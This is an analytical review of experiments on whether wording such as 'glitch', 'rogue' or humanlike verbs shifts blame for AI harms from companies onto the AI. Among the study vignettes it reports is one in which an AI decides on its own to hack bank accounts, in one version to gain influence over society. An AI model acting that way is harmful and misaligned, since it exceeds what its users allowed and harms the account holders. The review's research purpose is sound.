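The company's average rating was 2.8 points higher under the agentive wording, and its median was 1 point higher. The 95% interval for the difference in averages runs from about 5 points lower to 11 points higher. A small drop is therefore still possible, but a drop as large as the shift in the candle experiment, which would be about 12 points here, is very unlikely.

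Petersen and Almor acknowledge finding no differences in the averages, but reasonably argue that averages are a poor summary of ratings that bunch up at 0, 50 and 100. They turned to ordinal regression, which uses only the order of the ratings and doesn't assume that the step from 50 to 60 means the same as the step from 90 to 100. But the choice of method isn't the main reason the model and the table seem to disagree.

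The model also allowed the effect of the wording to depend on how much experience a student had with AI. Statisticians call this an interaction. In simplified form, for a student with a given level of experience:

effect of the wording = a + b × log(experience)

The "main effect" in the paper is *a*. It isn't the average effect across the class. It is the effect at the point where the logged experience score equals zero, which normally means a student with next to no experience of AI. (Researchers can shift the scores so that zero stands for a typical student, but the paper doesn't mention doing so.)

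An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose *a* is −6 points and *b* is +3, with 1 added to each experience score before taking the log because the log of zero is undefined. A student who reports no experience then rates the company 6 points lower under the agentive wording. A student at 10, the median in this class, rates it about 1 point higher, and a student at 50 nearly 6 points higher. The "main effect" is the 6-point drop for students with no experience, yet the average effect for the whole class could easily be zero or a slight rise. Both numbers would be correct, but a newspaper would be wrong to report the first as "wording gets companies off the hook."

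Petersen and Almor's description of the results for the company also conflicts with their published coefficients. They write that the agentive wording lowered the company's responsibility for all students, and did so more strongly for experienced ones. That pattern requires *a* and *b* to have the same sign, but *a* is negative (z = −2.01) and *b* is positive (z = 2.42). Opposite signs mean that the wording's effect on the least experienced students weakened or reversed as experience increased.

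One possible explanation is that the software took the agentive version as its baseline. A negative *a* would then mean that students with little experience held the company *more* responsible under the agentive wording, which is the opposite of the reported finding. The results for the AI's own responsibility have the same pair of signs, and there Petersen and Almor's description fits only if the agentive version was the baseline. This reading would also explain why the company's raw average was higher. The data are public, so somebody could settle the matter by running the model again. (The p-value has a smaller slip: a z of −2.01 corresponds to about 0.044, not 0.036.)

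Even a clear result would have been hard to attribute to grammar, because the two stories differ in several phrases. In the agentive version, the AI "tried" to give accurate advice from what it "knew" and made an "error." In the other version, the company "created" the model, which "was designed" to give accurate advice from "the company's data." The second version gives the company a larger role and hints at a design decision, and only the first calls the event an error. Any of these differences might influence readers. Both stories also end with a lawsuit against the company, which probably drew readers' attention to the company in either version.

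The result is therefore very weak evidence that agentive wording protects AI companies. Whichever version they read, students held the company the most responsible of the three parties, about 20 points above the AI. Experience mattered more than wording for the AI's rating. The least experienced quarter of the class gave the AI 60 on average, and the most experienced quarter gave it 34.

Petersen has since continued the work with eye-tracking and further judgment tasks. According to the abstract of the doctoral dissertation *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought* (Petersen, 2025), agentive wording can make AI systems seem more responsible for both good and bad outcomes. The abstract doesn't mention a corresponding drop in how responsible the companies seem. There is no reason to expect one when readers rate the AI and the company on separate scales, since they can blame the AI more without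 blaming the company less.

### Humanlike wording more generally

Companies and journalists also describe AI with verbs such as "thinks" and "decides," and several groups have tested whether these matter. Hindennach, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Mindful Explanations*, had 199 people read about an AI model that manages potato fields and picks a fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. In one version the model "can make decisions" and "considers" the pollution. In another it takes in agricultural data and performs calculations, and in a third the text doesn't explain how it works. (Two more versions featured a robot.)

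The mental verbs clearly raised people's ratings of how aware the AI was of the harm, by 0.84 standard deviations compared with giving no explanation. The estimated effect on the responsibility people assigned to the experts who built the system was negative, as critics would predict, at −0.54, but the 95% interval ran from −1.21 to 0.11, so the true effect could be zero.

Hindennach and colleagues emphasize a different result. They told all participants that the experts had known about the side effects, then asked them to rate the AI again. They report that readers of the mental verbs continued to hold the AI responsible, while the other readers held it somewhat less responsible than before. The estimate of this difference is also uncertain (0.46, with an interval from −0.17 to 1.08). With roughly 40 people per version, the experiment could detect only large effects, so it neither supports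 nor refutes the idea that such verbs shield developers from blame.

Two much larger studies found almost no effect, though neither tested exactly the question at issue here. In *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) asked 954 people to choose between pairs of fictional products, such as two drone systems or two legal advice tools. One product in each pair, selected at random, was described in humanlike terms and the other in plainer ones. When asked which they would trust for their own use, people picked the product with the humanlike description in 2,544 of 4,985 choices, or 51%. For a few products, the preference was stronger in one direction or the other. Participants had to choose one of the two, and some said they had chosen the lesser of two evils.

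Trust in a product is different from blame for a harm, and the two could rise together. A customer who trusted the pharmacy's chatbot may be angrier when it fails. The study is more useful as a warning that anyone who proposes a more accurate word for "hallucination" has to check what readers take it to mean. Some participants didn't realize that the plainer descriptions were about AI. One, reading about a personal assistant "powered by automatic pattern matching," said they would trust it with their data more than any AI.

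*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study that asked about responsibility. The researchers analyzed answers from 815 Americans, most of whom read seven or eight pages of explanatory articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Half of these texts used humanlike language, such as "how they think and make the decisions they do," and the researchers edited such language out of the other half. Before and after reading, participants read short cases of harm and ranked the user, the AI system and the "developer or deployer" from most to least responsible. In one case, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer wrong information about allergies, and the customer has a life-threatening reaction.

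The humanlike language made no detectable difference to where people ranked the developer. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect," and found moderate evidence that the language had no meaningful effect. The result held for articles on both language models and recommendation systems.

As a check, 97 of the participants instead read articles about the catastrophic risks of AI. Their view of AI's impact on society became much more negative, so a single reading session can change opinions. But their ranking of the developer didn't change either, and the data were about three times likelier under no change than under some change. This makes the main result harder to interpret. Opinions about responsibility may be unusually stable, or the rankings may have been too coarse to register a change, since a reader could rank the developer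 first both times but blame it much less the second time. The question also grouped developer and deployer together, so it couldn't detect blame shifting from one to the other.

A more basic limit is that everyone read the same descriptions of the harms. The humanlike wording came earlier, in general articles about how the technology works. The experiment tests whether that wording carries over to later judgments, and it seems not to, at least within an hour. A headline is different because it describes the event the reader is judging. Hou and colleagues note that repeated exposure might matter too. In their review, Freire and colleagues worry that humanlike framing distorts responsibility, but they say that establishing its causal importance will take more controlled and long-term research.

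### What a test of the labels would involve

Some related studies don't test the effect of the labels alone. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compares apologies from chatbots and includes hallucination as one of several kinds of error. One participant noted that mixing up a time zone is different from inventing an entire article. Because the errors themselves differ as well as their names, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the word "hallucination." *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) varies the AI's behavior but not the words used to describe it.

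A direct test would keep the error fixed and change only its label. Every reader of the pharmacy case would learn that the chatbot gave an adult dose for a two-year-old, but different groups would see this described as a "glitch," a "hallucination," a "malfunction," the act of a "rogue" chatbot, or simply a "false answer." "Rogue" would need its own group because it might raise blame on the developer while the others lower it, and averaging them together could hide both effects. Readers would need to rate the blame of the developer, the pharmacy, the father and the chatbot on separate scales. If they had to split 100% among the four, any extra blame they put on a "rogue" chatbot would have to come from somebody else, so the developer's share might fall even if readers thought it was just as blameworthy.

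Such a study would also need many more readers than most of those described here. An experiment needs about 64 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, close to the number Petersen and Almor had. To have the same chance of detecting a fifth of a standard deviation, it needs nearly 400 per version, or about 2,000 for the five labels. An effect that small would hardly be noticeable in one reader, but it could matter when a headline reaches millions.

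The most informative addition would be to tell half the readers that the developer knew about the one-in-fifty failure rate and released the model without a filter. If "glitch" works by filling a gap in what people know, its effect should shrink once they have the facts, and better reporting would largely solve the problem. The Super Bowl experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because the verbs made as much difference to people who had seen the video as to those who hadn't. But that result may not apply here, because the video didn't show what Timberlake intended, while a developer's test results would show what it knew.

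## Experiments that make the AI seem more humanlike or more independent

Several researchers have changed the AI in the story, not just the grammar. They gave it a personality or let it choose its own methods, then asked people whom they blamed for the harm. If the word "rogue" affects blame the way critics think, people should blame the company less when the AI seems more like a person.

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) reports three studies of whether an AI that seems to have a mind draws blame away from the people and companies around it. The paper opens with an episode from 2020 that shows why someone might expect this. Stanford's medical center included some administrators and remote workers on its list for early Covid vaccines but only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians. Its leaders apologized and attributed the oversight to "very complex algorithms." Protesters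 chanted "Algorithm sucks" and held signs that read "We don't trust them," so they may have blamed both the software and the leaders.

### Giving the AI a mind

Joo's Study 1 measured how people saw the AI without altering it. The 180 participants each read three stories based on real incidents, such as one about a photo app that tagged a man's African American friends as gorillas. They rated how much they thought the AI could plan, make intentional decisions, feel emotions and so on. Then they divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government (a fixed-total measure).

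On average, people assigned 40% of the responsibility to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI. People who rated the AI one point higher on the seven-point scale of perceived mind assigned it 3.8 percentage points more of the responsibility on average and the company 3.0 points less, with no reliable drop for the programmer or the government. According to one sentence in the results, the company's responsibility rose with the AI's perceived capacity for feeling, but that sentence repeats the figures for the AI's own responsibility, and the table of correlations shows a fall. Joo didn't assign anyone to see more or less of a mind in the AI, so some other difference between these people could explain both answers. For instance, someone who distrusts technology companies might also dismiss talk of machine minds as hype.

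Study 2 was an experiment in which some participants read about Tay, an AI that decided the order in which a university vaccinated its medical workers. The story described Tay as "a tall 30-year-old male" who had a dog and whose favorite movie was Star Wars. Others read about a nameless program that did the same job. A second story, about censored news, had the same two versions. This time the 163 participants rated each party's fault on a separate scale from 1 to 7.

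The AI's average rating was 3.03 when it had a personality and 2.36 when it didn't. The company's rating was also higher when the AI had a personality (6.04 compared with 5.63), as was the programmer's (6.13 compared with 5.78), though neither of these two increases was statistically significant. If the AI were serving as a scapegoat, the company's and programmer's ratings should have been lower.

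For Study 3, Joo went back to dividing 100%, and also described what the humans had done. A company called Videy planned and funded an AI that screened videos, a programmer called Hana developed it, and the algorithm and a management team decided together which videos were safe for children. A mother then found her three-year-old watching a gory cartoon over and over. In one version the AI was Tony, "a fun-loving guy" who played the guitar and could make intentional decisions. In the other it was just an AI. The 101 participants divided the responsibility like this:

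| Party | Share when the AI was "Tony" | Share when it was just an AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 10.2% | 5.8% |
| Management team | 30.1% | 31.0% |
| Programmer | 25.4% | 22.5% |
| Company | 23.2% | 29.5% |
| Government | 11.1% | 11.2% |

The company's share of the blame was 6.3 points lower when the AI was Tony, about a third of a standard deviation (d = −0.34). Joo reports a p-value of .045 from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed value would be about .09. A one-tailed test suits a precise prediction, but Joo had predicted only that some other party would lose blame, not which one. The table includes four other parties, so a fall this large in one of them wouldn't be very surprising even if Tony's personality had no effect on how people judged the company.

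The AI's share of the responsibility rose by only 4.4 points, less than the company's fell, and the programmer's rose by 2.8. Hana and the management team presumably work for Videy. Adding their shares to the company's gives 83.0% in the plain version and 78.7% in the Tony version, a drop of about four points for the firm as a whole. Even in the Tony version, the company's own share was more than twice the AI's.

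### Shares and ratings

Joo suggests that separate scales may have made it harder for people to distinguish the parties' roles, and warns that the results depend on how researchers measure blame. A simpler explanation for much of the discrepancy is arithmetic.

Suppose a reader of the pharmacy case rates everyone's blame from 0 to 100. She gives the AI developer 80, the pharmacy 48 and the father 32, which adds up to 160. Asked to divide 100% instead, she could keep the same proportions:

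share = one party's blame ÷ everyone's blame

The developer then gets 80 ÷ 160, or 50%, the pharmacy 30% and the father 20%. Now she sees the headline about a rogue chatbot and gives the chatbot a rating of 40. Her other ratings stay the same, so the total rises to 200. The chatbot gets 20%, and the developer drops to 40%. A researcher who used a fixed total would report that the word "rogue" had cut the developer's blame by ten points, while one who used separate scales would report no change. Even if the headline had made her angrier at the developer and she had raised its rating to 90, its share would still have fallen to 43%.

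A faint version of this appears in the averages from the vaccine and censorship stories. The company's rating rose when the AI had a personality, but its share of all four ratings combined fell by a trivial amount, from 30.0% to 29.6%.

When readers divide a fixed total of blame, researchers can't tell whether they are excusing the company or just adding another culprit. Separate scales can show the difference, but a company that already averages about 6 out of 7 has little room to rise. This ceiling doesn't explain why Joo found no drop, since the rating had plenty of room to fall. The Super Bowl experiment also used a fixed total for blame, so part of the wording's apparent effect on Justin Timberlake's share could reflect what people thought about chance. The separate question about his fine doesn't have that problem.

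The same arithmetic complicates a correlation reported in *The effects of AI anthropomorphism on trust and responsibility*, by Mello and colleagues. In the study, 430 people read six descriptions of good and bad things done by an AI home assistant, which was very humanlike, slightly humanlike or not humanlike at all. People blamed the assistant more when it was humanlike. Participants who held the AI more responsible also held the company less responsible, with a correlation of −0.68, which the paper calls strong evidence that responsibility moves from the company to the AI.

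How much the −0.68 correlation shows depends on the question people answered. If two parties share a fixed total, the correlation between their shares is exactly −1 whatever anyone thinks. With three parties whose shares vary equally, it averages −0.5. In Joo's Study 1, the programmer's and the government's shares had a correlation of −0.62, though nobody suspects people of using the government as a scapegoat for programmers. If people rated each party on a separate scale, −0.68 would be much stronger evidence, because it would mean that they treat responsibility as something one party gives up when another takes it on. The abstract mentions only "ratings of responsibility to multiple actors," which fits either method.

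The correlation also compares people with one another, whereas the critics' claim is about the effect of changing the description. Some people think a machine can't be responsible for anything, so they hold the company fully responsible, while others think a machine can be responsible. That disagreement alone would produce a negative correlation, even if making the assistant friendlier changed nobody's view of the company. A direct test would compare the company's average rating across the three versions of the assistant, but the abstract doesn't include this comparison.

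Mello and colleagues see a perverse incentive here, because a company that gave its product a personality would get more trust when things went well and less blame when they didn't. Their other study supports the claim about trust. In it, 309 people talked with a chatbot, and humanlike language made them trust it more. For the claim about blame, the evidence so far is that people blame the product more.

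*Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work in which people blamed a humanlike robot more than a machinelike one for a failed task. In another experiment, people gave more of the blame or credit to a robot that behaved autonomously than to one that didn't, even when its autonomous behavior hadn't directly contributed to the task.

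### Letting the AI choose the crime

An AI can seem independent without seeming humanlike, and independence is closer to what "rogue" means. Carro and Lagnado varied independence directly in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. In their stories, a widely used AI breaks into hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank after an exchange with a user called Henry Brown. In the low-independence version, Brown tells the AI to get money by infiltrating the bank. In the medium-independence version, he asks it only to "generate money quickly," and it decides on its own to hack the accounts. In the high-independence version, he only mentions that he wants to fund a political campaign, and the AI concludes that money would increase its influence over society.

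About 160 British and American participants rated how much Brown and the AI were to blame, each on a scale from 0 to 100. A similar number then read versions of the low and medium stories that also described the AI's developer. In the low version, the developer had learned from testing that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the medium version, the developer hadn't done enough security testing, which experts said could have anticipated the failure. The average blame ratings were:

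| Independence of the AI | Developer in the story | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI | Blame on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 87 | 47 | – |
| Low | Yes, ignored its test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Medium | No | 50 | 74 | – |
| Medium | Yes, tested too little | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| High | No | 49 | 73 | – |

When the story has no developer, the AI's blame rises from 47 to 74 if it chooses the crime itself. Brown's blame falls by even more, but that is mostly to be expected, since he now asks for money instead of ordering a bank robbery. Medium and high independence are easier to compare because Brown is innocent of the hack in both stories. The most rogue-like AI, described as wanting power for its own purposes, got no more blame than the one that chose a criminal way to carry out an innocent request.

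People also blamed the AI less than a human for the same decision. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI told Brown to make money and he decided to rob the bank, Brown's blame averaged 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same decision. In another swapped story, a "rogue AI system" instructs Brown to break into the bank, and participants put the AI's blame at 57. Its blame was 26 in the story where it only tells him to make money and isn't called "rogue." Because the instruction also changed from criminal to innocent, this comparison can't isolate the effect of the word.

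Participants blamed the developer heavily in both stories that included it. In the medium version, they blamed the developer more than they blamed the AI that robbed the bank. They also rated the developer about as much of a cause as the AI (82 and 73, a difference that could be chance) and far more of a cause than Brown (38). Most importantly for the critics' claim, they blamed the developer at least as much when the AI acted on its own initiative (82) as when it obeyed a criminal (78).

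That comparison is imperfect because the developers did different things. Releasing a product despite bad test results is usually worse than testing it too little, so one might expect participants to blame the second developer less. They did think it was less able to foresee the harm (a rating of 62, compared with 81), but they blamed it just as much. One possible reason is that the low version had a thief for people to be angry at. Another is that people think developers have a special duty to test a machine that makes its own decisions, as the rival hypothesis about "rogue" predicts.

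Adding the developer made no detectable difference to the AI's blame rating, but Brown's fell from 50 to 36 in the medium story. The drop is a little odd, because the new version made him look worse. He left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping, although the developer said it expected users to watch the system continuously. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the drop is only just significant (p = .044), it comes from comparing two separate experiments, and the analysis doesn't show that Brown's rating fell by more than the AI's.

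Still, something similar happened when Carro and Lagnado left the developer out and described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Brown's blame fell to 28, though the story accused nobody new of negligence. Participants used separate scales, so they could have left his rating unchanged. Blame can therefore shift even when the scales don't require it, and adding suspects may be enough to reduce the blame placed on the least guilty person.

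These results are weaker evidence about companies that keep their decisions quiet. Every participant who rated the developer had just read about an investigation that found it negligent. Once a firm has been found negligent, the AI's independence seems to be a poor excuse. The critics worry about readers who never learn of any negligence because the news report is about a rogue machine, and no version of the bank story put participants in that position.

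### Blaming the machine and its maker together

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, looked at blame on all three parties (the AI, its developer and the company or hospital that used it) in a larger set of experiments with 1,153 people in total. In one, a company's AI rejects a job applicant. In two others, a hospital's AI classifies a patient as non-critical, and in some versions the patient then dies. Participants rated each party on a separate scale from 0 to 6.

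Some participants also read the AI's reason for its decision. An ordinary reason, such as a lack of experience, did not change how much they blamed anyone. When the AI's stated reason for rejecting Taylor was that she was a woman, participants blamed the developer clearly more and the user somewhat more, but their blame of the AI hardly changed. They seem to have treated the AI's sexism as evidence about the people who built it. A death had its largest effect on blame for the hospital.

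Lima and colleagues then asked people to explain in their own words why they had or hadn't blamed the AI. Those who said the AI was at fault rated its blame about 1.8 points higher than others did, and the developer's blame 0.3 points higher. Those who objected to blaming software at all tended to blame the developer slightly less. If blaming the AI reduced the blame placed on its developer, the first group should have blamed the developer less than others did, and the second group more.

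This is still a small correlation between people's answers. The clearest sign of a different pattern came from the first hospital experiment, where people who mentioned the developer or hospital in their explanations blamed the developer a little more than those who didn't. But in the combined data, blame on the AI and on the developer rose together. Lima and colleagues suggest that people may think of the AI and its developer as more or less the same thing, so that blaming one is a way of blaming the other. Or they may see the developer as a supervisor who has to answer for a subordinate.

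They also tried to vary how independent the AI seemed. Some readers of the final hospital story learned that the AI had worked out which patients to prioritize without explicit rules from its developer. This barely changed how much control people thought the developer had, and it had no detectable effect on blame for any of the three parties. Because perceived control barely changed, the experiment couldn't show what happens when an AI seems autonomous. The single word "rogue" may also fail to make a chatbot seem independent to readers who are sure that programmers control what computers do.

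### A human who could have taken over

Research on car crashes suggests a different effect, with people blaming the manufacturer more when the car is more autonomous. Lima and colleagues cite earlier work finding that people hold users more responsible when a car isn't fully autonomous, and blame developers more when it is. Joo also cites studies in which greater autonomy went with more blame on manufacturers and governments after a crash.

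The reason is probably control, since people can easily imagine the person at the wheel of a car with a manual mode braking in time to prevent the crash. If the car has no manual mode, they look for someone else who could have prevented it and settle on the manufacturer. Elish's "moral crumple zone" describes the same shift of blame toward the operator, and it suggests that a firm might protect itself better by stressing how much control its customers have than by calling its product uncontrollable. In the pharmacy case, the AI company would probably rather talk about the pharmacist who should have checked the chatbot's answers than about a chatbot nobody could restrain.

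Henry Brown's trip to the grocery store is a partial counterexample. Participants who read that he was supposed to be supervising the AI blamed him less than participants who read nothing about supervision. But a driver can see the road, whereas Brown had no particular reason to think his assistant was robbing a bank. The same story also described the developer as having skimped on testing. An inattentive operator may protect a firm from blame mainly when people don't know about the firm's own failures or when the operator had a realistic chance of noticing the danger. Testing this would take an experiment that varied the manual control and the developer's negligence separately.

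### When blame on the AI replaces blame on the firm

People readily blame an AI, but when they rate each party separately, there is little sign that they blame the company less as a result. Joo found no drop in blame for the company on separate scales, and Lima and colleagues found that blame for the AI and blame for its developer went together. The students in Petersen and Almor's study, who also used separate scales, held the company most responsible. The evidence that blame shifts from the company to the AI comes mainly from people who had to divide a fixed total, and in Joo's experiment the shift was a few points.

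Some decisions outside the laboratory also require people to divide a fixed total of blame. Jurors who have to assign percentages of fault face the same constraint as Joo's participants, which is why the mock-juror results matter. If the form lists the AI and a company pays according to its percentage, every point assigned to the AI could save the company money, even when the jurors are just as angry with the company as before. Headlines impose a similar limit because they usually have room for one subject. Other decisions don't require dividing blame. A person choosing whether to boycott a company can be angry at the chatbot as well, and a regulator can penalize a developer without first deciding how much of the fault was the machine's.

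## Experiments on the explanations companies give

In most of the experiments so far, an outside narrator described the harm. When real harm occurs, the company is often the first to describe it, and it usually wants to keep its customers as well as avoid blame. Marketing researchers study how these explanations affect people's opinion of the company.

They compare several kinds of response. After the toddler's overdose, the pharmacy could try any of these, or several at once:

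- Denial: "Our chatbot never recommended that dose."
- Excuse: "A technical error affected some answers."
- Scapegoating: "The AI ignored our instructions," "Our supplier's model was faulty," or "The father misused the chatbot."
- Apology: "We offered this chatbot to parents without checking it properly, and we are sorry."
- Correction: "From today, a pharmacist will review every answer about children."

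Crisis researchers ask whether the public thinks the cause of a crisis lay inside the firm and whether the firm could have controlled it. Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures* that both are harder to judge when an AI fails. Calling the failure a "technical error" usually concedes that the cause was inside the firm but suggests that nobody could have controlled it. Scapegoating places the cause outside the firm, but this is less effective when a company blames its own AI, which is still closely tied to the company.

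### An algorithm's mistake or an employee's

In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Abi (2021) tested whether people forgive a brand more easily when a mistake is made by an algorithm rather than an employee. In one experiment, 251 people read about Fiat Chrysler's recall of 4.8 million vehicles with faulty cruise control. Some read that a computer algorithm at the company had made the mistake behind the fault, and others read that employees had. Opinion of the brand averaged 4.59 in the algorithm group and 4.17 in the employee group (higher is more favorable), a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The gap was twice as large in a similar comparison involving an investment company.

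Two other experiments measured what people did. In one, 157 people read about an electronics retailer whose fundraising advertisement promised to "Destroy the Chinese Virus." They could then donate some of their $1.50 fee to the World Health Organization through the retailer. They gave 21 cents on average if algorithms had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had. In the other, 177 students typed out a newspaper article and were then told that the computer had lost their work because of a glitch. When the lab administrator attributed the glitch to an algorithm error, 64% agreed to type the article again, compared with 42% when the administrator attributed it to human error. All of the students heard the word "glitch," so this experiment tests the effect of the glitch's stated cause, not of the word.

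These experiments compare an algorithm's mistake with an employee's, whereas critics care about how an algorithm's mistake compares with a firm's decision to use or release the algorithm. Participants who read that algorithms had designed the advertisement also still largely believed that a human at the retailer caused the error, rating that belief 5.8 out of 7, compared with 6.3 in the other group.

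Srinivasan and Abi argue that people see less of a mind in an algorithm, so they hold it less responsible and judge the brand less harshly. Participants in the Fiat Chrysler experiment did rate the algorithm lower on both mind and responsibility. But by the published coefficients, this explanation accounts for only 0.13 of the 0.42-point gap. Among participants who assigned equal responsibility, those who saw more of a mind in whoever made the mistake liked the brand more. This larger, opposite effect would on its own have favored the employees by about 0.38 points. Something else must therefore explain most of the gap, perhaps a belief that software is easier to fix than staff.

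### When the advantage disappears

Four further experiments changed the algorithm or its task. These are the average opinions of the brand:

| What went wrong | Algorithm's mistake | Human's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Bad investments | 4.25 | 3.63 |
| The same, with the algorithm named "Charles" | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| Offensive posts on Twitter | 4.76 | 4.20 |
| The same, with an algorithm that learns from past data | 4.21 | 4.20 |
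| University applicants' test scores | 4.46 | 3.99 |
| University applicants' personality ratings | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| Clothes chosen without the customer | 3.82 | 3.37 |
| Clothes chosen together with the customer | 3.41 | 3.48 |

The advantage vanished when the algorithm had a human name ("Charles"), learned from data or interacted with customers. When it judged applicants' personalities, its mistake hurt the university more than an employee's did. The "Charles" result comes closest to a test of wording, because the two versions of the program differed only in the name. Donations to a food charity through the investment company also fell when the program was called "Charles", from $2.05 to $1.60 out of a possible $5. However, participants were about equally likely in both versions to think a human was the source of the error, so it isn't clear that the name worked by making the program seem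 human.

A modern chatbot learns from data, converses with customers, often has a name and handles many subjective requests. If these results carry over to chatbots, a company gains little by blaming its chatbot. But Srinivasan and Abi tested each feature separately, and on much simpler systems.

They also tested corrections, using another version of the Fiat Chrysler story in which the company promised either more human supervision or more technological supervision. After an algorithm's mistake, opinion of the company averaged 4.13 when it promised human supervision and 4.71 when it promised technological supervision. In *Sorry, Siri*, an article by Brooks, Srinivasan advises firms to highlight technological supervision, but says that if they use humans, "it may be wiser to not publicize it." The pharmacy might therefore protect its image by not mentioning that a pharmacist now checks every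 answer, even though that check could be the better safeguard.

### Discrimination by an algorithm

Anger is more closely related to blame than liking a brand is. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2023) tested whether people are less angry when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. In one experiment, 770 Americans read about AeonTech, a fictional software company that hired almost no women because whoever screened the applications gave women lower ratings. Outrage at the discrimination averaged 73 out of 100 when the screener was a human resources specialist and 61 when it was a self-learning AI system. An initial sample of about 240 had shown no significant difference, so the researchers registered a larger one. Adding participants this way can produce false positives, but the result remained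 significant under a stricter statistical threshold and was repeated in five more experiments.

Participants thought the AI was less motivated by prejudice than a human, and this statistically accounted for the difference in outrage. Ignorance of the technology doesn't seem to explain the difference. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger gap between their outrage at a human and at an algorithm.

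The effect on the company was much weaker. In another experiment, people first read only that AeonTech used an AI or a specialist to screen applicants. Outrage at the company was already higher with the AI (24 compared with 11). After people learned of the discrimination, outrage rose to 65 with the AI and 60 with the specialist, a difference that could be due to chance. Outrage therefore rose less with the AI, but it did not end up lower. When another group compared two discriminating companies, they judged the one that used an algorithm slightly less harshly (54 compared with 60 on a combined measure of blame, punishment and anger).

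Information about the developer had a larger effect. Bigman and colleagues told some participants that a company known for being hostile to women had built the hiring program. These participants' outrage averaged 5.83 out of 7, almost the same as the 5.85 for a human who discriminated. Average outrage was 5.52 when the story didn't mention the developer and 4.96 when the developer was a company known for treating women well. As in the hiring experiment by Lima and colleagues, people connected the program's sexism with its makers. Leaving the developer's record out of a news report may therefore reduce outrage more than using the word "algorithm" does.

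*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports a contrary result. In four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. This is only a conference poster, but it makes the direction of the effect less certain.

### Explaining a chatbot's failure

Newer studies involve chatbots, though the two from 2025 described here don't repeat the comparison between a machine's mistake and an employee's. Jimenez Barreto and colleagues studied "mirroring," in which a company denies responsibility and blames the public for misusing its AI. They first showed 58 Americans a news report that listed the firm, its customers, the chatbot and the developer as possible culprits for a chatbot's failure. Participants disagreed about who was responsible.

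In the main experiment, 586 people read about a fictional airline whose chatbot had failed. The news story blamed one of the same four parties, and the airline then blamed its customers, with or without expressing empathy. When the airline showed no empathy, its reputation averaged 3.96 out of 7 if the news had also blamed customers and 3.46 if the news had blamed anyone else. With empathy, the scores were 4.28 and 4.29.

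Jimenez Barreto and colleagues conclude that empathic mirroring can significantly reduce the damage to a firm's reputation. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that a sympathetic denial does better than a cold one. Every version of the airline denied responsibility, so the experiment can't show whether an apology or silence would have worked better. The published results also combine the stories that blamed the airline, the chatbot and the developer, so they can't show whether an airline does better when the news blames its chatbot than when it blames the airline. The critics' argument depends on that comparison. The airline also never blamed its supplier, as the pharmacy might well do.

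In *Who's Sorry Now*, 162 people chose between pairs of apologies from a chatbot. The apologies were rote (little more than "I'm sorry"), empathic (acknowledging the trouble caused) or explanatory (giving a reason for the mistake). People generally preferred the explanatory ones. But when the chatbot had steered a woman toward nursing or teaching, they preferred the empathic ones, and some saw the explanatory apology's mention of biased training data as an excuse. Across all the mistakes, about 12% of the people who rejected an explanatory apology complained that it made excuses or shifted blame.

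When the error was a hallucination (an invented citation), participants did not clearly favor any type of apology. The explanatory version said that the chatbot responds from patterns in its training data "without real-time verification." This describes the mechanism reasonably well but doesn't mention that someone chose to offer the chatbot without such verification. In about a fifth of the comments on the invented citation, participants accepted that AI has limitations, and in nearly as many they expressed a loss of trust. The same explanation could therefore make an error seem normal to some people and the product useless to others.

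The researchers also asked whether chatbots control their own actions and are responsible for the consequences. About 39% of the answers described chatbots as mere code, 31% pointed to the humans who make or use them, and 30% said that machines lack consciousness. These categories offer limited support for the researchers' conclusion that people distinguish between the code, the programmers and the company. They don't count programmers and companies separately, and a person who calls a chatbot "just code" may be denying that it can be responsible at all. The apologies in the study all came from the chatbot rather than the company, so the results don't show how customers would react to a company that admitted its own bad decision.

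Calling a failure technical may not be the best excuse. *Off the Mark* (Mueller, Kuester and von Janda, 2022) distinguishes technical errors, such as offering patients the wrong appointment times, from social errors, where the output may be mathematically correct but violates a social norm. Severe errors of both kinds hurt the company, but people reacted worse to minor technical errors than to minor social ones. A company that calls a mildly offensive answer a malfunction could be choosing the less forgivable description. This is a guess, because the experiments compared different errors, not different descriptions of the same error.

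### Opinion of a brand and blame

Naming the investment program "Charles" made people think worse of the company. This seems to conflict with Joo's experiment, in which giving the AI a personality slightly lowered the company's share of the blame. Both results can be true if people treat a named assistant like a member of staff, since customers who blame a rude waiter often blame the restaurant too. Srinivasan and Abi didn't ask participants how responsible Charles was, so their experiment can't confirm this.

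Bigman and colleagues found a third pattern when they described the hiring algorithm to 737 people as either a humanlike judge with its own tastes or a tool that performs calculations. People rated the humanlike version as more prejudiced (60 versus 46 out of 100), but outrage averaged 52 in both groups. One experiment with a named algorithm is therefore not enough evidence that a humanlike system damages the brand.

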